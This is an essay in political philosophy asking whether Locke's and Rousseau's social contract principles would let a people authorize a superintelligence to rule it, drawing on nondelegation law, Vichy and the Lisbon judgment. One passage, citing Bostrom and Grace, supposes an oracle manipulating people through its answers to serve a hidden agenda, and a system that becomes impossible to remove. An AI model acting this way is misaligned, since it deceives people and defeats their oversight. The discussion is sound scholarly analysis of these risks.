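# Locke and Rousseau on whether a people may authorize a superintelligence to rule it

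## The question and the ideas it depends on

John Locke (1632–1704) and Jean-Jacques Rousseau (1712–1778) belong to the social contract tradition, in which a government's authority rests on the agreement of the people it governs. Both set limits on what people can agree to. In section 141 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke wrote that a legislature may not transfer its power to make laws to anyone else. Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), held that a people can neither give its will away nor appoint someone to will for it.

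Would these limits forbid a people from authorizing a superintelligence to override its decisions? A superintelligence is an artificial system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, including government. A people authorizes such a system when the people or their institutions give it the right to decide for them. The system overrides the people when it sets aside their decisions and claims the right to be obeyed. A system that only advises overrides nobody, however often people follow its advice.

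No superintelligence exists, so far as anyone knows, and neither Locke nor Rousseau wrote about machines. They argued about kings, assemblies and conquerors, so one has to check the premises of each argument to see whether it would also apply to a superintelligence.

The question is also whether a people has the right to make this arrangement, which is separate from whether doing so would be wise. G. D. H. Cole's introduction to *The Social Contract* attributes to Rousseau the principle that a fact can never give rise to a right. On that principle, a ruler is not entitled to obedience merely because the people obey or because it governs well. A people that gave its lawmaking to an incompetent machine would have made a mistake whatever its rights were, so the harder case is a machine that governs well.

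### Selling, delegating and entrusting

In the older language of law and philosophy, to alienate something is to transfer it to someone else so that you no longer hold it. A woman who sells her house has alienated it. The buyer may then paint it black or knock it down, and she has no more standing to object than any neighbour.

She can instead appoint an agent to let the house for her, an arrangement called delegation. The agent finds tenants and signs leases in her name, but she still owns the house. She can give the agent instructions, and can dismiss the agent and do the work herself.

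Or she can entrust the house to someone by putting it in trust for her children. The trustee manages it and need not take her orders from week to week. But he holds it for a stated purpose, and a court can remove him if he moves in himself and lets the roof rot.

A tenant paying rent each month might not notice which of these had happened, but it determines what the original owner can still do when something goes wrong. The same holds for the power to make laws. A people that has alienated the power has no right to take it back. One that has delegated it can take it back at any time, with or without a reason. One that has entrusted it can take it back if the holder uses it against its purpose, so somebody has to judge whether the holder has done so. A court judges this for the house, but it is much less clear who would judge it for a government.

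### The view that Locke and Rousseau opposed

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, in *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625), argued that a people may transfer its sovereignty completely to another. He defined sovereign power as power whose acts no other human will can annul. He was answering writers who said that this power always stays with the people, and that they may therefore restrain and punish a king who abuses it.

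Grotius noted that Jewish and Roman law both allowed a man to enter servitude under whatever master he pleased. If one person may do this, he argued, a whole people may do the same and transfer its sovereign rights "without reserving any portion to themselves", in exchange for better government and more certain protection. He answered the objection that this could turn out badly by saying that every form of government has its dangers. Just as individuals may choose among better and worse ways of living, he held, a people may choose its form of government, and its right depends on what it wills, whatever the merits of the form.

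Grotius had many examples of peoples who chose to submit to a ruler. The Campanians surrendered their city, lands and temples to Rome. The Cappadocians refused the popular government that the Romans offered them, saying they could not live safely without a king. Some of these examples are poor evidence of free choice, since the Campanians, for instance, were desperate when they surrendered. But Grotius thought that escaping destruction or famine was a good reason to surrender, and did not think that such desperation made the surrender void.

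Grotius also dealt with two arguments for popular control. One was that whoever sets up a power keeps control over it. He accepted this only where the power lasts as long as those who set it up want it to. Where it has become a fundamental part of the established law, he argued, they have to obey it like everyone else. He cited Valentinian, who told the soldiers who had made him emperor that the choice had been theirs, but that they were now his subjects.

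The other argument was that rulers hold power for the benefit of the ruled, who may therefore remove a bad ruler. Grotius agreed that most governments exist mainly to benefit the ruled, but he compared the king to a child's guardian, who has authority over the child even though his office exists for the child's benefit. A guardian can lose his office for mismanagement because he has a superior to judge him. A king, Grotius argued, has no superior on earth, so only God can judge him. Anyone who claims that rulers hold their power in trust has to answer this argument.

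The argument depends on comparing a people that submits to a ruler with a man who sells himself into slavery. If a man has no right to sell himself, the comparison doesn't show that a people has one. Even if he does have that right, a people may differ from a man in ways that matter. Rousseau begins his reply, in book I, chapter 4 of *The Social Contract*, by asking what a people could get in return.

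The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes reached a similar result in *Leviathan* (1651) by relying on representation instead of slavery. In chapter 16 he distinguished the actor, who speaks or acts for someone else, from the author, who owns what the actor does. To act by authority is to act on a commission from the person whose right it is. The author owns only what falls within the commission's limits, unless it is given "without stint", in which case the author owns everything the actor does.

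In chapter 17, Hobbes uses this to explain how a state comes into being. Each person says to every other, in effect, "I authorize and give up my right of governing myself" to this man or this assembly, on condition that you do the same. The person or assembly they name is the sovereign. Hobbes thought nothing weaker would keep the peace, because an agreement would not hold without a power to enforce it, and people who shared a ruler for only one battle or war would fight each other again when it ended.

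The consequences follow in chapter 18. Subjects may not change the form of government, or move their allegiance to someone else, without the sovereign's permission, because each has promised the others to own whatever the sovereign does. Those who voted against the sovereign have to accept the majority's choice. Nor can anyone plead that the sovereign broke the agreement, and for this Hobbes gave several reasons:

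- The subjects made their covenant with one another. The sovereign was not a party to it and promised nothing.
- The sovereign could not have made a covenant with the people as a whole, because before there is a sovereign they are a crowd of individuals and not yet one body.
- If the sovereign had made a separate covenant with each individual, it would be void. Any act that a subject complained of would be that subject's own act, since the subject had authorized it.
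- If the two sides disagreed about whether there had been a breach, no judge could settle it, and they would be back to fighting.

Hobbes allowed that a sovereign may act wickedly, but he denied that it can do its subjects an injustice, because nobody can do an injustice to himself. In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, he said that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them. That condition limits a weak king's claim to obedience, but it would give subjects very little help against a superintelligence.

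Grotius thought that a people might choose total surrender but had other options, such as dividing power with its king along agreed lines. Hobbes thought that dividing the main powers of government would ruin the state, and that a lasting state therefore needed something close to total surrender.

Hobbes's theory seems to allow a machine to be sovereign, since it depends on the subjects accepting their representative's acts as their own. Hobbes himself always wrote of the sovereign as a man or an assembly of men, and he did not consider an artificial thing that acts for people. In chapter 16 of Leviathan, inanimate things appear only as things that somebody represents, as when an overseer acts for a bridge.

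### Constituent power

Constituent power is political theorists' term for the power of a people to set up or replace its form of government, as distinct from the powers that government then has. Citizens use constituent power when they vote to abolish a parliament and put a council in its place, whereas a parliament that raises a tax uses a power the constitution gives it. The term became common during the French Revolution, after Locke and Rousseau had written, but the idea is older. Grotius was arguing about it when he denied that those who set up a power always keep control of it.

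The distinction between a legislature and a people matters because a rule that binds the legislature might not bind the people. A legislature gets its power from the people, so even if it may not pass that power on, the people might still be free to place it where they like. In the same way, an agent may not hand your house keys to a stranger, but you may. Showing that a people cannot install a superintelligence either requires a further argument that there are some things a people has no right to give away.

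### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described several types of advanced AI system, which differ in how far they act by themselves. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an "open-ended mandate" to act in the world and pursue broad and possibly very long-range objectives.

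Bostrom uses "sovereign" to describe how an AI system operates, whereas Grotius and Hobbes use it for a ruler with a right to be obeyed. A system can be a sovereign in Bostrom's sense without having any such right. A self-driving car might qualify, and Katja Grace notes in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a reading guide to this part of Bostrom's book, that an AI that worked in an office and didn't take over anything would still count.

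Grace suggests that the types differ partly in oversight, meaning how much continuing say humans have in what the system does. On this scale, the difference between a genie and a sovereign is small. Each type could also more or less imitate the others, so the labels reflect different ways of controlling a system and are a poor guide to what it can do.

Leaving the final decision to humans still carries risks. Bostrom warned that an oracle might choose its answers to manipulate people into serving a hidden agenda. Grace raises a problem that can arise without bad intent. A system that describes its plans before acting has to leave out most of the details, because there are far more than people can take in. If it has misunderstood what people value, it will not be able to identify the details they would have wanted to hear about.

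### Seven test cases

"Authorizing a superintelligence" could mean many things, and an argument that rules out one may not rule out another. The seven arrangements below differ in who gives the power, what the power is, and whether anyone can take it back.

1. The system drafts laws and the people vote on each one. A draft has no force until they approve it.
2. An elected legislature passes a statute that hands the system the power to make laws.
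3. A referendum gives the system the power to make laws for a fixed term, and the people can remove it.
4. A referendum gives the system the power to make laws permanently, for stated ends and under published laws, and the people can remove it for breach of these terms.
5. The terms are the same as in case 4, but nobody can in fact remove the system.
6. The system enacts what it predicts the people would will, without asking them.
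7. In an emergency of fixed length, the system may suspend laws but may not make any.

Case 1 is the mildest. The system legally overrides nobody, because each proposal becomes law only if the people ratify it by vote. It is close to an oracle, so what Bostrom and Grace say about manipulation and missing detail applies to it. If voters cannot understand what they are voting on, their approval may be worth less than it looks.

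A legislature hands over power in case 2, and the people do so in cases 3 and 4. Hobbes would not have objected to case 2 if the legislature was sovereign and gave up its sovereignty in plain words. He thought that a sovereign who kept the title but granted away one essential power, such as command of the army, had granted nothing. Locke would have objected to case 2, because he argues in section 141 that a legislature may not transfer its power to make laws.

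Case 3 is closer to delegation because the people can dismiss the system. The fixed term does not settle whether the arrangement is delegation. Rome sometimes appointed a dictator for a short period, and Grotius insisted that this officer was fully sovereign while he served, because no other power could annul his acts. The dictator held the same right as a permanent sovereign, but only for a time, as someone may hold a right of way over land without owning the land.

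Case 4 has the form of a trust, and Case 5 has the same wording. But the system in Case 5 might be impossible to remove, because it controls the means of removing it or because the country can no longer run its hospitals and power stations without it. Kings sleep and grow old, so they rarely raised so sharply the question of whether people still have a right to dismiss a ruler they have no way of dismissing.

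In case 6 nobody votes. The case depends entirely on the accuracy of a forecast, which raises the question of whether a correct forecast of a decision can substitute for the decision itself. In case 7 the system can suspend a law but cannot replace it with another. This is a narrower power than the Roman dictator had on Grotius's account, in which Romans observed the dictator's will as law.

### Contract theory and the AI now in use

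Scholars have already applied social contract theory to AI, though mostly to questions other than whether a superintelligence may rule. In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff (2025) compare how governments use and oversee AI today with the theories of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau and two twentieth-century American philosophers, John Rawls and Robert Nozick. They consider systems that help governments make decisions about welfare claims, policing and immigration.

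They test these arrangements for three kinds of legitimacy: whether authority follows established rules, whether it meets moral standards such as fairness, and whether the people under it accept it as rightful. They also look for consent, which may be explicit, tacit (inferred from conduct, such as living in a country and using its roads) or hypothetical (what reasonable people would agree to under fair conditions). Hypothetical consent partly resembles case 6, but the system in case 6 predicts what the actual people would will, not what they would accept if they were reasonable and impartial.

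Chung and Schiff find that present practice falls short by the standards of all five theories. For Locke, tacit consent requires a realistic way out, which citizens lack if they must use automated systems to file taxes or prove their identity. For Rousseau, citizens must write the rules they obey, which they cannot do when officials build the rules into software the public never sees. The paper's remedy draws on all five writers. Following Hobbes, it says every AI system in public use should have a named authority that is legally answerable for it. Following Locke, it says decisions that affect rights should be reversible, and following Rousseau, that citizens should help write the rules, for instance through citizens' assemblies. It also takes tests for fairness from Rawls and, from Nozick, the demand that people keep practical alternatives to dealing with the system.

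The paper compares theories with general features of AI governance and does not measure how citizens regard any particular system. Its diagnosis is plausible, but the problems it finds are mostly that nobody asked for citizens' consent and nobody could read the rules. In case 4, the referendum would supply explicit consent, and the system would govern under published laws. The lack of consent today does not show whether citizens could validly give it.

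The remedy also assumes that an accountable human authority stays above the machine, and an authorization to override would put that in doubt. Chung and Schiff treat AI systems as "structural mediators of political power", meaning that people and institutions govern one another through them. They leave the idea of an AI system as an actor in the social contract to later work.

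## Locke's rule that a legislature may not hand on the power to make laws

Chapter 11 of the *Second Treatise* sets four limits on any legislature. It may not hold arbitrary power over people's lives and fortunes, it must govern by published, standing laws, and it may not take property without consent. Section 141 adds that it may not transfer its lawmaking power to anyone else. This last limit concerns who makes the laws, so a parliament could not transfer its power to a superintelligence even if the superintelligence would write better laws.

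### The argument of section 141

Locke, in the *Second Treatise*, calls the holder of the lawmaking power "the legislative", whether that is one person or an assembly. His argument against transferring the power has five steps:

1. Nobody has authority to make laws for a society unless the people give it to them.
2. The people alone decide who makes their laws, and they do so by setting up a legislative.
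3. A body that holds its power by grant has only as much as the grant conveyed.
4. The people granted their legislative a power to make laws. They did not grant it a power to make legislators.
5. The legislative therefore has no power to transfer its lawmaking to anyone else.

Locke's argument in section 141 rests on what this particular grant of power contained. His opening sentence reads like the Latin legal maxim that a delegate cannot delegate, but his argument is narrower. The maxim is false as a general rule, since a woman who appoints an agent to let her house can allow him to hire an assistant. Few people would deny that a body has only the power it received, so Locke's argument depends mostly on step 4, the claim that the people granted a power to make laws and nothing more. He argues for this claim only briefly there. He imagines a people agreeing to obey laws made by "such Men,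 and in such Forms", and he infers the limits of the grant from those words.

Locke gives a better reason in section 134. He says a command counts as law only if the legislature chosen by the public has sanctioned it, because nobody can make laws for a society without its consent. A patient who consents to an operation by one surgeon has not consented to an operation by anyone that surgeon names. Similarly, if a legislature could choose its own replacement, people would owe obedience to someone they had never accepted.

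Section 142 repeats the rule in wider terms. The legislative may not place its power "any where but where the people have".

Locke argues in section 212 that a society is held together by having one will, which the legislative declares. When someone the people have not appointed makes laws, nobody has to obey those laws, the government dissolves, and the people may set up a new legislative. In case 2, where a legislature passes a statute handing the system the power to make laws, the vote alone might change very little, since a void statute can go unused. The government would dissolve once the system began making laws in the legislature's place. Citizens would then owe the system no obedience and could choose a new lawmaker.

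### The people's freedom to appoint another lawmaker

The rule binds the legislature but not the people. In section 141, where he sets out the rule, Locke says that only the people can choose the form of their government. In section 132, he allows them to keep the power to make laws or give it to a few people or to one, for life or for a limited time. When a limited grant runs out, he says, the community may place the power "into what hands they please".

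But they may not be free to do so at any moment. In section 134, Locke calls the legislative "unalterable" in the hands where the community has placed it. In section 243, he says that if the people set no end date, the power cannot return to them while that government lasts, unless the rulers forfeit it by misconduct. Read strictly, this means a people with a well-behaved parliament of unlimited duration could not simply vote to replace it. A constitution that provides for amendment by referendum avoids the difficulty, because the people reserved that power when they made the original grant. Without such a provision, a referendum installing a superintelligence would be harder to justify on Locke's account.

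### Whether "such Men" excludes a machine

In context, Locke's phrase "such Men" means "these lawmakers and no others", so it does not limit the people's choice to human beings. Locke was describing the usual case in 1689, when there were no other candidates, and his argument works just as well if the people name a council of women or a machine.

Other passages give better reasons for wanting human lawmakers. In section 94, Locke says that peoples felt safe only once they had put lawmaking in assemblies, whose members had to live under the laws they made. In section 138, he says that people have little to fear for their property when the assembly's members become ordinary subjects again after it dissolves. A machine never returns to private life and has no wages to tax or house to seize, so it could make laws without ever suffering from them.

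Appointing a machine would therefore remove a safeguard that Locke valued, but he does not make this safeguard a condition of a valid appointment. He warns in section 138 that a permanent assembly may come to think its interests differ from everyone else's, without saying that the people could never have appointed one. He does reject absolute monarchy outright in section 90, on the separate ground that its subjects have nobody to appeal to.

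Locke's rule requires that the people choose whoever makes the laws, but when they choose a machine, it can be unclear what they have chosen. Suppose a referendum appoints a system that a company can retrain whenever it likes. The company, which no voter appointed, could then change the laws by retraining the system. An upgrade would raise a similar doubt about whether the new version is the one the people authorized. Locke did not face this problem with assemblies because he could assume that their members would stay the same people between elections. To satisfy his rule, people granting power to a machine would need to specify which changes to it require a new vote.

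### A constitution that permits the transfer

According to *Delegation at the Founding* (2021), by the American law professors Mortenson and Bagley, the English natural law writer Thomas Rutherforth thought Locke had shown that holding power does not by itself entitle rulers to transfer it. But Rutherforth, writing in the 1750s, suggested that a people that gave someone the power to make laws could also give him the right to pass it on. A constitution could then allow parliament to hand its lawmaking power to another body, and Locke's rule would be a default that the people can change by saying so. Mortenson and Bagley doubt that this is the best reading of Locke.

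Rutherforth's suggestion has some merit, because if the legislature's power depends entirely on what the people granted, they can grant it a power to make legislators. But Locke also says that only laws made by those whom the people have "Chosen, and Authorised" can bind them, and under a general permission parliament would choose the new legislators.

The wording of the permission therefore matters. If the constitution names a particular system and lets parliament decide when to hand over power, the transfer seems to satisfy Locke's rule, because the people have chosen their lawmaker and parliament chooses only the date. If the constitution lets parliament transfer its power to anyone it likes, Locke's text counts against the transfer, because the people have not chosen the new lawmaker themselves.

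### What counts as a transfer

Legislatures routinely let other bodies write binding rules. A statute may require drinking water to be safe and leave a ministry to set the limit for lead. If this transfers lawmaking power, nearly every modern government violates Locke's rule in section 141.

American lawyers have argued about this at length, and both sides cite Locke. The US Constitution vests the federal legislative powers in Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give those powers away, but it may leave an agency some discretion if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025) calls the doctrine remarkably lax. The Supreme Court has used it to strike down a statute only twice, both in 1935.

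Mortenson and Bagley argue that the founders had no such doctrine, and that at most some of them thought a legislature could not alienate its power. They read section 141 the same way, arguing that Locke used "transfer" as property lawyers did, for permanent alienation, and "delegation" for a power that the giver can supervise and take back.

They also point to the views Locke was opposing. Jean Bodin, the French theorist of absolute monarchy, had claimed that a people could give up its sovereignty to a king, and Francis Bacon that Parliament could lawfully abolish itself and give its authority to the king. If Locke was answering claims like these, he was not objecting to a legislature that lets a ministry set limits for lead.

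A rule of this kind would almost never apply. Mortenson and Bagley say Congress could break it only by transferring all its authority to the President forever and declaring that its own later acts would have no force.

Wurman (2021) replies that Locke's vocabulary is less consistent than Mortenson and Bagley suggest. In section 135, Locke uses "transfer" in discussing the people's own grant to the legislature, which on their account was a delegation. Wurman also argues that a ban on permanent transfers would forbid nothing, since no Congress can bind the next one.

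Wurman also makes the practical objection that if Congress gives a power to the President, the President can veto a law that would take it back. Representative John Randolph raised this objection in 1803 to a bill that let President Jefferson govern the Louisiana Territory. Wurman concludes that delegating legislative power to the executive amounts to alienating it, whatever the wording of the statute.

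*Delegating or Divesting?* (Hamburger 2020) reads Locke as barring the legislature from transferring lawmaking power, even revocably. Hamburger relies partly on section 212, which he reads as treating the violation as occurring as soon as people make laws without the public's appointment. He also cites the Septennial Act of 1716, by which a Parliament with a three-year term gave itself seven years. John Snell, a Tory, quoted section 141 against the change, and Hamburger takes this to show that people at the time applied Locke's rule to revocable delegations. The example is weaker than he suggests, because Snell was objecting to members who gave themselves four years that the voters had not given them, and nobody had delegated power to a different body.

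The argument of section 141 favours the stricter reading, though its wording does not settle the dispute. None of the argument's five steps depends on how long a transfer lasts. If a parliament lends its power to a general for a year, people spend that year under laws made by someone they did not choose, even though parliament has the right to end the arrangement.

The stricter reading still needs an account of what lawmaking is. Section 134 mentions subordinate powers within a state, so Locke expected other officials to give orders under the legislature's laws. Even Hamburger (2023) accepts that the Constitution left the executive much room to make rules. In a reply to their critics, Mortenson and Bagley (2022) argue that eighteenth-century theory offered no neat way to classify rulemaking as legislative or executive by its scope, subject or effect. Chief Justice John Marshall admitted in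 1825 that nobody had drawn an exact line between the important subjects a legislature must regulate itself and the details others may fill in.

### The recent American rulings

The Supreme Court returned to the doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided on 27 June 2025. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects contributions that help make communications services available nationwide. Justice Elena Kagan, quoted in Notice & Comment's *What FCC v. Consumers' Research Means*, described the issue as whether Congress had given away its power to the FCC, or the FCC had given away its power to a private company.

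The Court held, by six votes to three, that neither had happened. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*, Congress had given the FCC enough guidance, and the FCC had kept all the decisions for itself and taken only non-binding advice from the company.

The justices disagreed about how much discretion is too much, but according to Notice & Comment, Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result, and Justice Neil Gorsuch, who dissented, both thought that a wider grant of power needs tighter limits. Howe and Shemtob (2025) report in *Justices pass on opportunity to further limit the power of federal agencies* that Gorsuch also doubted that the intelligible-principle test works.

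The Court later held, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (20 February 2026), that a statute on economic emergencies did not authorize the President to impose tariffs. The Court was interpreting the statute and did not replace the test for delegation. Three justices relied on the Court's reluctance to find extraordinary delegations in ambiguous wording, according to the summary issued with the opinion (Supreme Court, 2026).

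Gorsuch went further in a separate opinion, which Reason (2026) discusses. He found nothing in Article I of the Constitution to suggest that some of Congress's powers "may be given away and possibly lost forever to the President". His worry resembles Wurman's. Justice Clarence Thomas thought the limits on delegation did not apply to power over external affairs, because it fell outside "core legislative power".

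### An AI that fills in regulations

Suppose a statute requires factories to keep workers' exposure to chemicals at a safe level, and an AI system works out the limit for each of several thousand substances.

If the system only proposes limits and an official decides on them, both readings of Locke allow it. The system's role is like that of the private company that advised the FCC. But an official who signs three hundred limits a day without reading them is not really deciding on them.

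The readings differ if the system's limits become binding without an official's approval. Mortenson and Bagley's reading allows this as long as the legislature supervises the system and can change its rules or take the power back. On the stricter reading, the answer depends on what the legislature has already decided. If the statute requires only that exposure be "safe", the system has to decide how many illnesses are acceptable and at what cost to industry, which looks like making law. The system's task looks much more like filling in a detail if the statute allows no more than one worker in 100,000 to fall ill, because the system then has only to calculate the concentration that would achieve this.

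Wurman's point about the veto applies less to an AI than to a president. Wurman suggests that Congress might properly delegate tasks to committee staff because it controls them completely. A legislature could try to keep an AI system in the same position, with no veto and no independent standing.

With a superintelligence, this control might be only formal. The system could issue more rules in a week than legislators could read in a year, with each rule depending on many others. The legislature would still have the right to repeal any of them, but it might not know which ones it could repeal without causing a disaster. Mortenson and Bagley's defense of delegation assumes that the legislature continues to supervise and control the delegated power. If such control requires more than a legal right to repeal, this arrangement could fail their condition too.

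A statute might go further and let the system make whatever rules it thought good for the public. England's Parliament did something similar in 1539, when it passed an Act giving Henry VIII's proclamations the force of statutes, with exceptions meant to protect his subjects' lives, liberties and property. It repealed the Act under his successor. Mortenson and Bagley treat the Act as the most notorious example of a long practice of lawful delegation. They note that James Wilson, who helped draft the US Constitution, condemned it but did not think it strictly unconstitutional.

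Wurman answers that the comparison with England proves little, because Parliament could change the unwritten English constitution whenever it liked. Locke denied that a legislature could have this power over its own constitution. Locke's argument implies that Henry's Parliament had no right to pass the Act, even though a later Parliament could repeal it.

### The French parliament's vote of 10 July 1940

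France's parliament handed over an even greater power in 1940. On 10 July, less than three weeks after the armistice with Germany, its two chambers met at Vichy as a National Assembly, the body that could amend the constitution. By 569 votes to 80, they gave the government full power to issue a new constitution under the authority and signature of Marshal Philippe Pétain. The nation was supposed to ratify the new constitution, but Pétain never submitted one. On 11 July, he made himself head of state, took over the power to make laws, and adjourned both chambers until he chose to recall them.

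René Cassin, a law professor who had joined Charles de Gaulle in London, argued in December 1940 that the vote was void. He held that the Assembly could amend the constitution itself but had no right to give that power to someone else. The Free French also objected that the members had not voted freely, in a defeated and partly occupied country.

Cassin was arguing about French law, but his main point follows the same reasoning as Locke's section 141, except that it concerns the power to make a constitution rather than the power to make laws. Defenders of the vote could reply that the Assembly was entitled to change the constitution, including the rule on who could change it, and that giving this power to Pétain was therefore an amendment like any other.

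By Locke's argument, a people that lets an assembly amend its constitution has not thereby let it appoint another body to do the amending. For the same reason, a parliament cannot validly use its amending power to give itself permission to install a superintelligence; that permission has to come from the people.

On 9 August 1944, de Gaulle's provisional government declared that the Republic had never ceased to exist in law. It annulled the constitutional and legislative acts that the authorities in mainland France had issued since 16 June 1940, including the law of 10 July. This gives Cassin's argument only limited support, because the winning side decided on the annulment and no court had to rule on his reasoning. The annulment also went back to the day Pétain was asked to form a government, more than three weeks before the 10 July vote, so the improper delegation cannot have been its only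 ground.

The 1944 ordinance that annulled Vichy's laws required an express finding that a particular act was void, and many everyday rules stayed in force. By then, people had married, traded and gone to court under Vichy's rules for four years. A country that had spent twenty years under a superintelligence's laws would find it much harder to undo them, even if it was sure the system had never had the right to make them.

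Vichy also supports Wurman's practical objection. The chambers still existed in July 1940, but they could not take the power back once only Pétain could call them back into session.

### The Lisbon judgment

Article 23 of the German constitution, the Basic Law, expressly allows the federation to transfer sovereign powers to the European Union. The Federal Constitutional Court considered how far this permission extended after members of parliament and others challenged Germany's approval of the Treaty of Lisbon, which increased the Union's powers. On 30 June 2009, the Court found the treaty compatible with the Basic Law, but it held up ratification until parliament had passed a new law giving itself a larger role in European decisions.

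The Court also limited what German state bodies may do in the future. They may not take Germany into a European federal state, because that would irrevocably transfer sovereignty and surrender the people's right of self-determination. Only the German people, acting directly, may take that step. State bodies also may not give the Union the power to decide how far its own powers extend. And they must leave the national parliament enough to decide, in fields such as criminal law, public spending and education, for German elections to matter.

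Like Mortenson and Bagley's reading of Locke, the judgment allows a legislature to transfer some powers but not to surrender the people's sovereignty for good. It is stricter about how much power a legislature may give away short of that surrender. By the judgment's reasoning, a parliament might let a superintelligence set water prices under a law that the parliament could repeal, but it could not let the system decide which other subjects to take over.

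The comparison has limits. The Court was interpreting one country's constitution, which permitted transfers to a union of democracies that Germans help to govern. It did not say that a legislature could make the same transfers to a machine. It also left open whether principles such as human dignity would limit what constitution the German people could adopt.

### What the rule means for cases 2 and 3

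Section 141 forbids the statute in case 2 because the legislature would be choosing a lawmaker, which the people never gave it the power to do. Mortenson and Bagley's reading would allow the statute if the legislature really could take the power back. But this reading is hard to reconcile with Locke's argument, since people would still live under laws made by something they had not chosen. The statute could be valid if the people had already named the system in their constitution. Both readings can allow a system that only fills in details under laws the legislature has made.

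Section 141 does not forbid case 3, in which a referendum appoints the system for a fixed term and the people can remove it, because the people choose their own lawmaker, as Locke says only they can. They would need to act through a procedure their constitution allows, or at a time when the power to make laws has returned to them. They would also need to know what they were appointing, including who could alter it during its term.

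The system would then be the legislature, and section 141 would apply to it. It could not extend its own term, as Parliament did in 1716. It could not pass its power to another system, even a more capable one it had designed, unless the people voted for the change. The appointment would still be valid only if the people had the power they were trying to give, and Locke thought that nobody has arbitrary power over his own life.

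## Locke's limit on what a people itself can give away

A people that appoints a superintelligence by referendum satisfies section 141 of Locke's *Second Treatise of Government*, because it is choosing its own lawmaker. But Locke set another limit, which applies to the people as well as to parliaments. Nobody can give away more power than he has, and nobody has arbitrary power over his own life. A referendum therefore could not give a superintelligence arbitrary power over people's lives, however large the majority.

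### The steps of the argument

Locke spread the argument over several chapters. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Human beings are God's workmanship and therefore his property, so a man has no right to destroy himself, or to destroy anyone else at will (section 6).
2. Nobody can give another person more power than he has himself (sections 23 and 135).
3. A man therefore cannot, even by his own consent, give someone the power to take his life whenever that person pleases (section 23).
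4. A legislature holds only the combined power of the society's members, each of whom handed over what he had (section 135).
5. No legislature can therefore hold arbitrary power over people's lives and fortunes (section 135).

Locke extends his argument from one person to a whole people by claiming that a legislature holds only the combined power of the society's members. Grotius had compared the two to reach the opposite conclusion, that a nation may enslave itself because a man may. Locke can accept the comparison because he denies that a man may enslave himself. A people can't gain that right by acting together, just as a thousand people can't vote themselves the right to sell a house that none of them owns.

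Locke holds that nobody can give away a power over his own life, yet in section 3 he defines political power as a right to make laws with penalties of death. He derives a government's right to execute people from a power that individuals have over wrongdoers. Before there is any government, he says, everyone may punish those who break the law of nature, and may kill a murderer. People hand this power over when they form a society (section 130). Section 8 limits it to punishments that "calm reason and conscience" find proportionate to the offence. A people could therefore give a superintelligence the power to punish murderers, but not the power to kill an innocent person whenever it judged the death useful.

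Locke also answers Grotius's evidence that Jewish law let a man sell himself. In section 24 he agrees that men did so, but "only to drudgery, not to slavery". The master had to release the servant at a fixed time and could not kill him, and a servant who lost an eye or a tooth at his master's hands went free. Locke says that once two people agree on limited power in return for obedience, there is no slavery between them. He therefore allows some very unequal bargains, as long as the power has limits.

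On Locke's account, a person can become a true slave only by committing an act that deserves death. The victim may then spare the offender and put him to work. Locke took an active part in making policy on colonial slavery, and according to *Locke’s “Of Slavery,” Despotical Power and Tyranny*, scholars still disagree about whether he defends slavery. His exception for people who forfeit their lives by a crime does not apply to citizens who vote in a referendum, so it cannot support a superintelligence that claims to rule by consent.

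In section 137, Locke adds that even if people had the power to set up an arbitrary ruler, nobody could suppose that they meant to, because they form governments to make their lives and property safer. Without a government, a man can at least defend himself against others who are roughly as strong as he is. If he submits to an arbitrary ruler, he disarms himself and arms the ruler. Locke thinks it much worse to be exposed to one man who commands 100,000 than to 100,000 men acting separately.

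This argument is weaker than the claim that people lack the power, because it concerns only how a judge should read a grant. If a constitution authorizes a system to "govern", a court should not read that as permission to kill at will. But a people could write that permission in plain words, and Locke would then have to rely on the claim that they had no such power to give.

### What is left without God's ownership

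That claim begins with the religious premise that God owns every man, which Olsthoorn (2020) argues is essential in *Self-Ownership and Despotism*. Locke also says that every man has a property in his own person, which seems to contradict this premise. Olsthoorn resolves this by distinguishing a man's person from his life. On this reading, you own your person in that you are born under nobody's authority and are free to choose whose to accept, but your life belongs to God and you have only the use of it. You can therefore place yourself under almost any ruler, except one with an arbitrary power of life and death.

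Olsthoorn reads Locke as saying that submitting to a despot by consent is impossible, not just wrong. Olsthoorn illustrates the difference with a painting by Cézanne. A buyer who agreed to preserve it never acquired a right to destroy it, whereas one who bought it outright has that right, though using it may be wrong. Locke thinks people hold their lives on terms like the first buyer's. If Locke thought people had a right to submit to a despot and were only wrong to use it, a people that chose a despot might still be bound by that choice.

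Some scholars think Locke gave up the religious premise. In section 23 he says that a slave who finds his life too hard can resist his master and so "draw on himself the death he desires". Michael Zuckert, whose view Olsthoorn discusses, takes this to mean that people own their lives after all. Olsthoorn answers that Locke returns to the idea of God's workmanship in section 56, and that his main argument against arbitrary government depends on it. Olsthoorn seems to be right about the argument, since without that idea nothing in section 135 explains why a man has no power over his own life.

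Many people today do not believe that God owns them, and many believers would not base public law on that belief. Locke gives another reason in section 6, that a man may not "quit his station wilfully", but it is also religious. The *John Locke* entry in The Ethics of Suicide traces it to Plato and explains it as a duty not to desert the post God has assigned us.

Essential Scholars (2022) considers the argument from workmanship one of Locke's weaker ones. Its account of his case for natural freedom starts from an unpublished note of the late 1670s, where he wrote that moral rules exist to help people attain happiness. A morality based on happiness is a poor defence against a superintelligence that governs well, because it seems to favour submitting to one if people would be happier under its rule.

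Section 135 already contains a better substitute. Locke says there that nobody has arbitrary power over himself "or over any other", and the second half of this claim needs no theology. Mary cannot authorize a ruler to kill Tom at will, because she has no right to do so herself. Similarly, 70 percent of voters cannot put everyone under a superintelligence with unlimited power, because even if each of them may do what she likes with her own life, they have no such right over the other 30 percent.

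The majority cannot pass on more power than the members gave it, even if the 30 percent agreed to accept majority decisions when they joined the society. Locke says in section 132 that the majority has the whole power of the community, but in section 131 he says that this power never extends further than the common good, because each member joined to protect himself.

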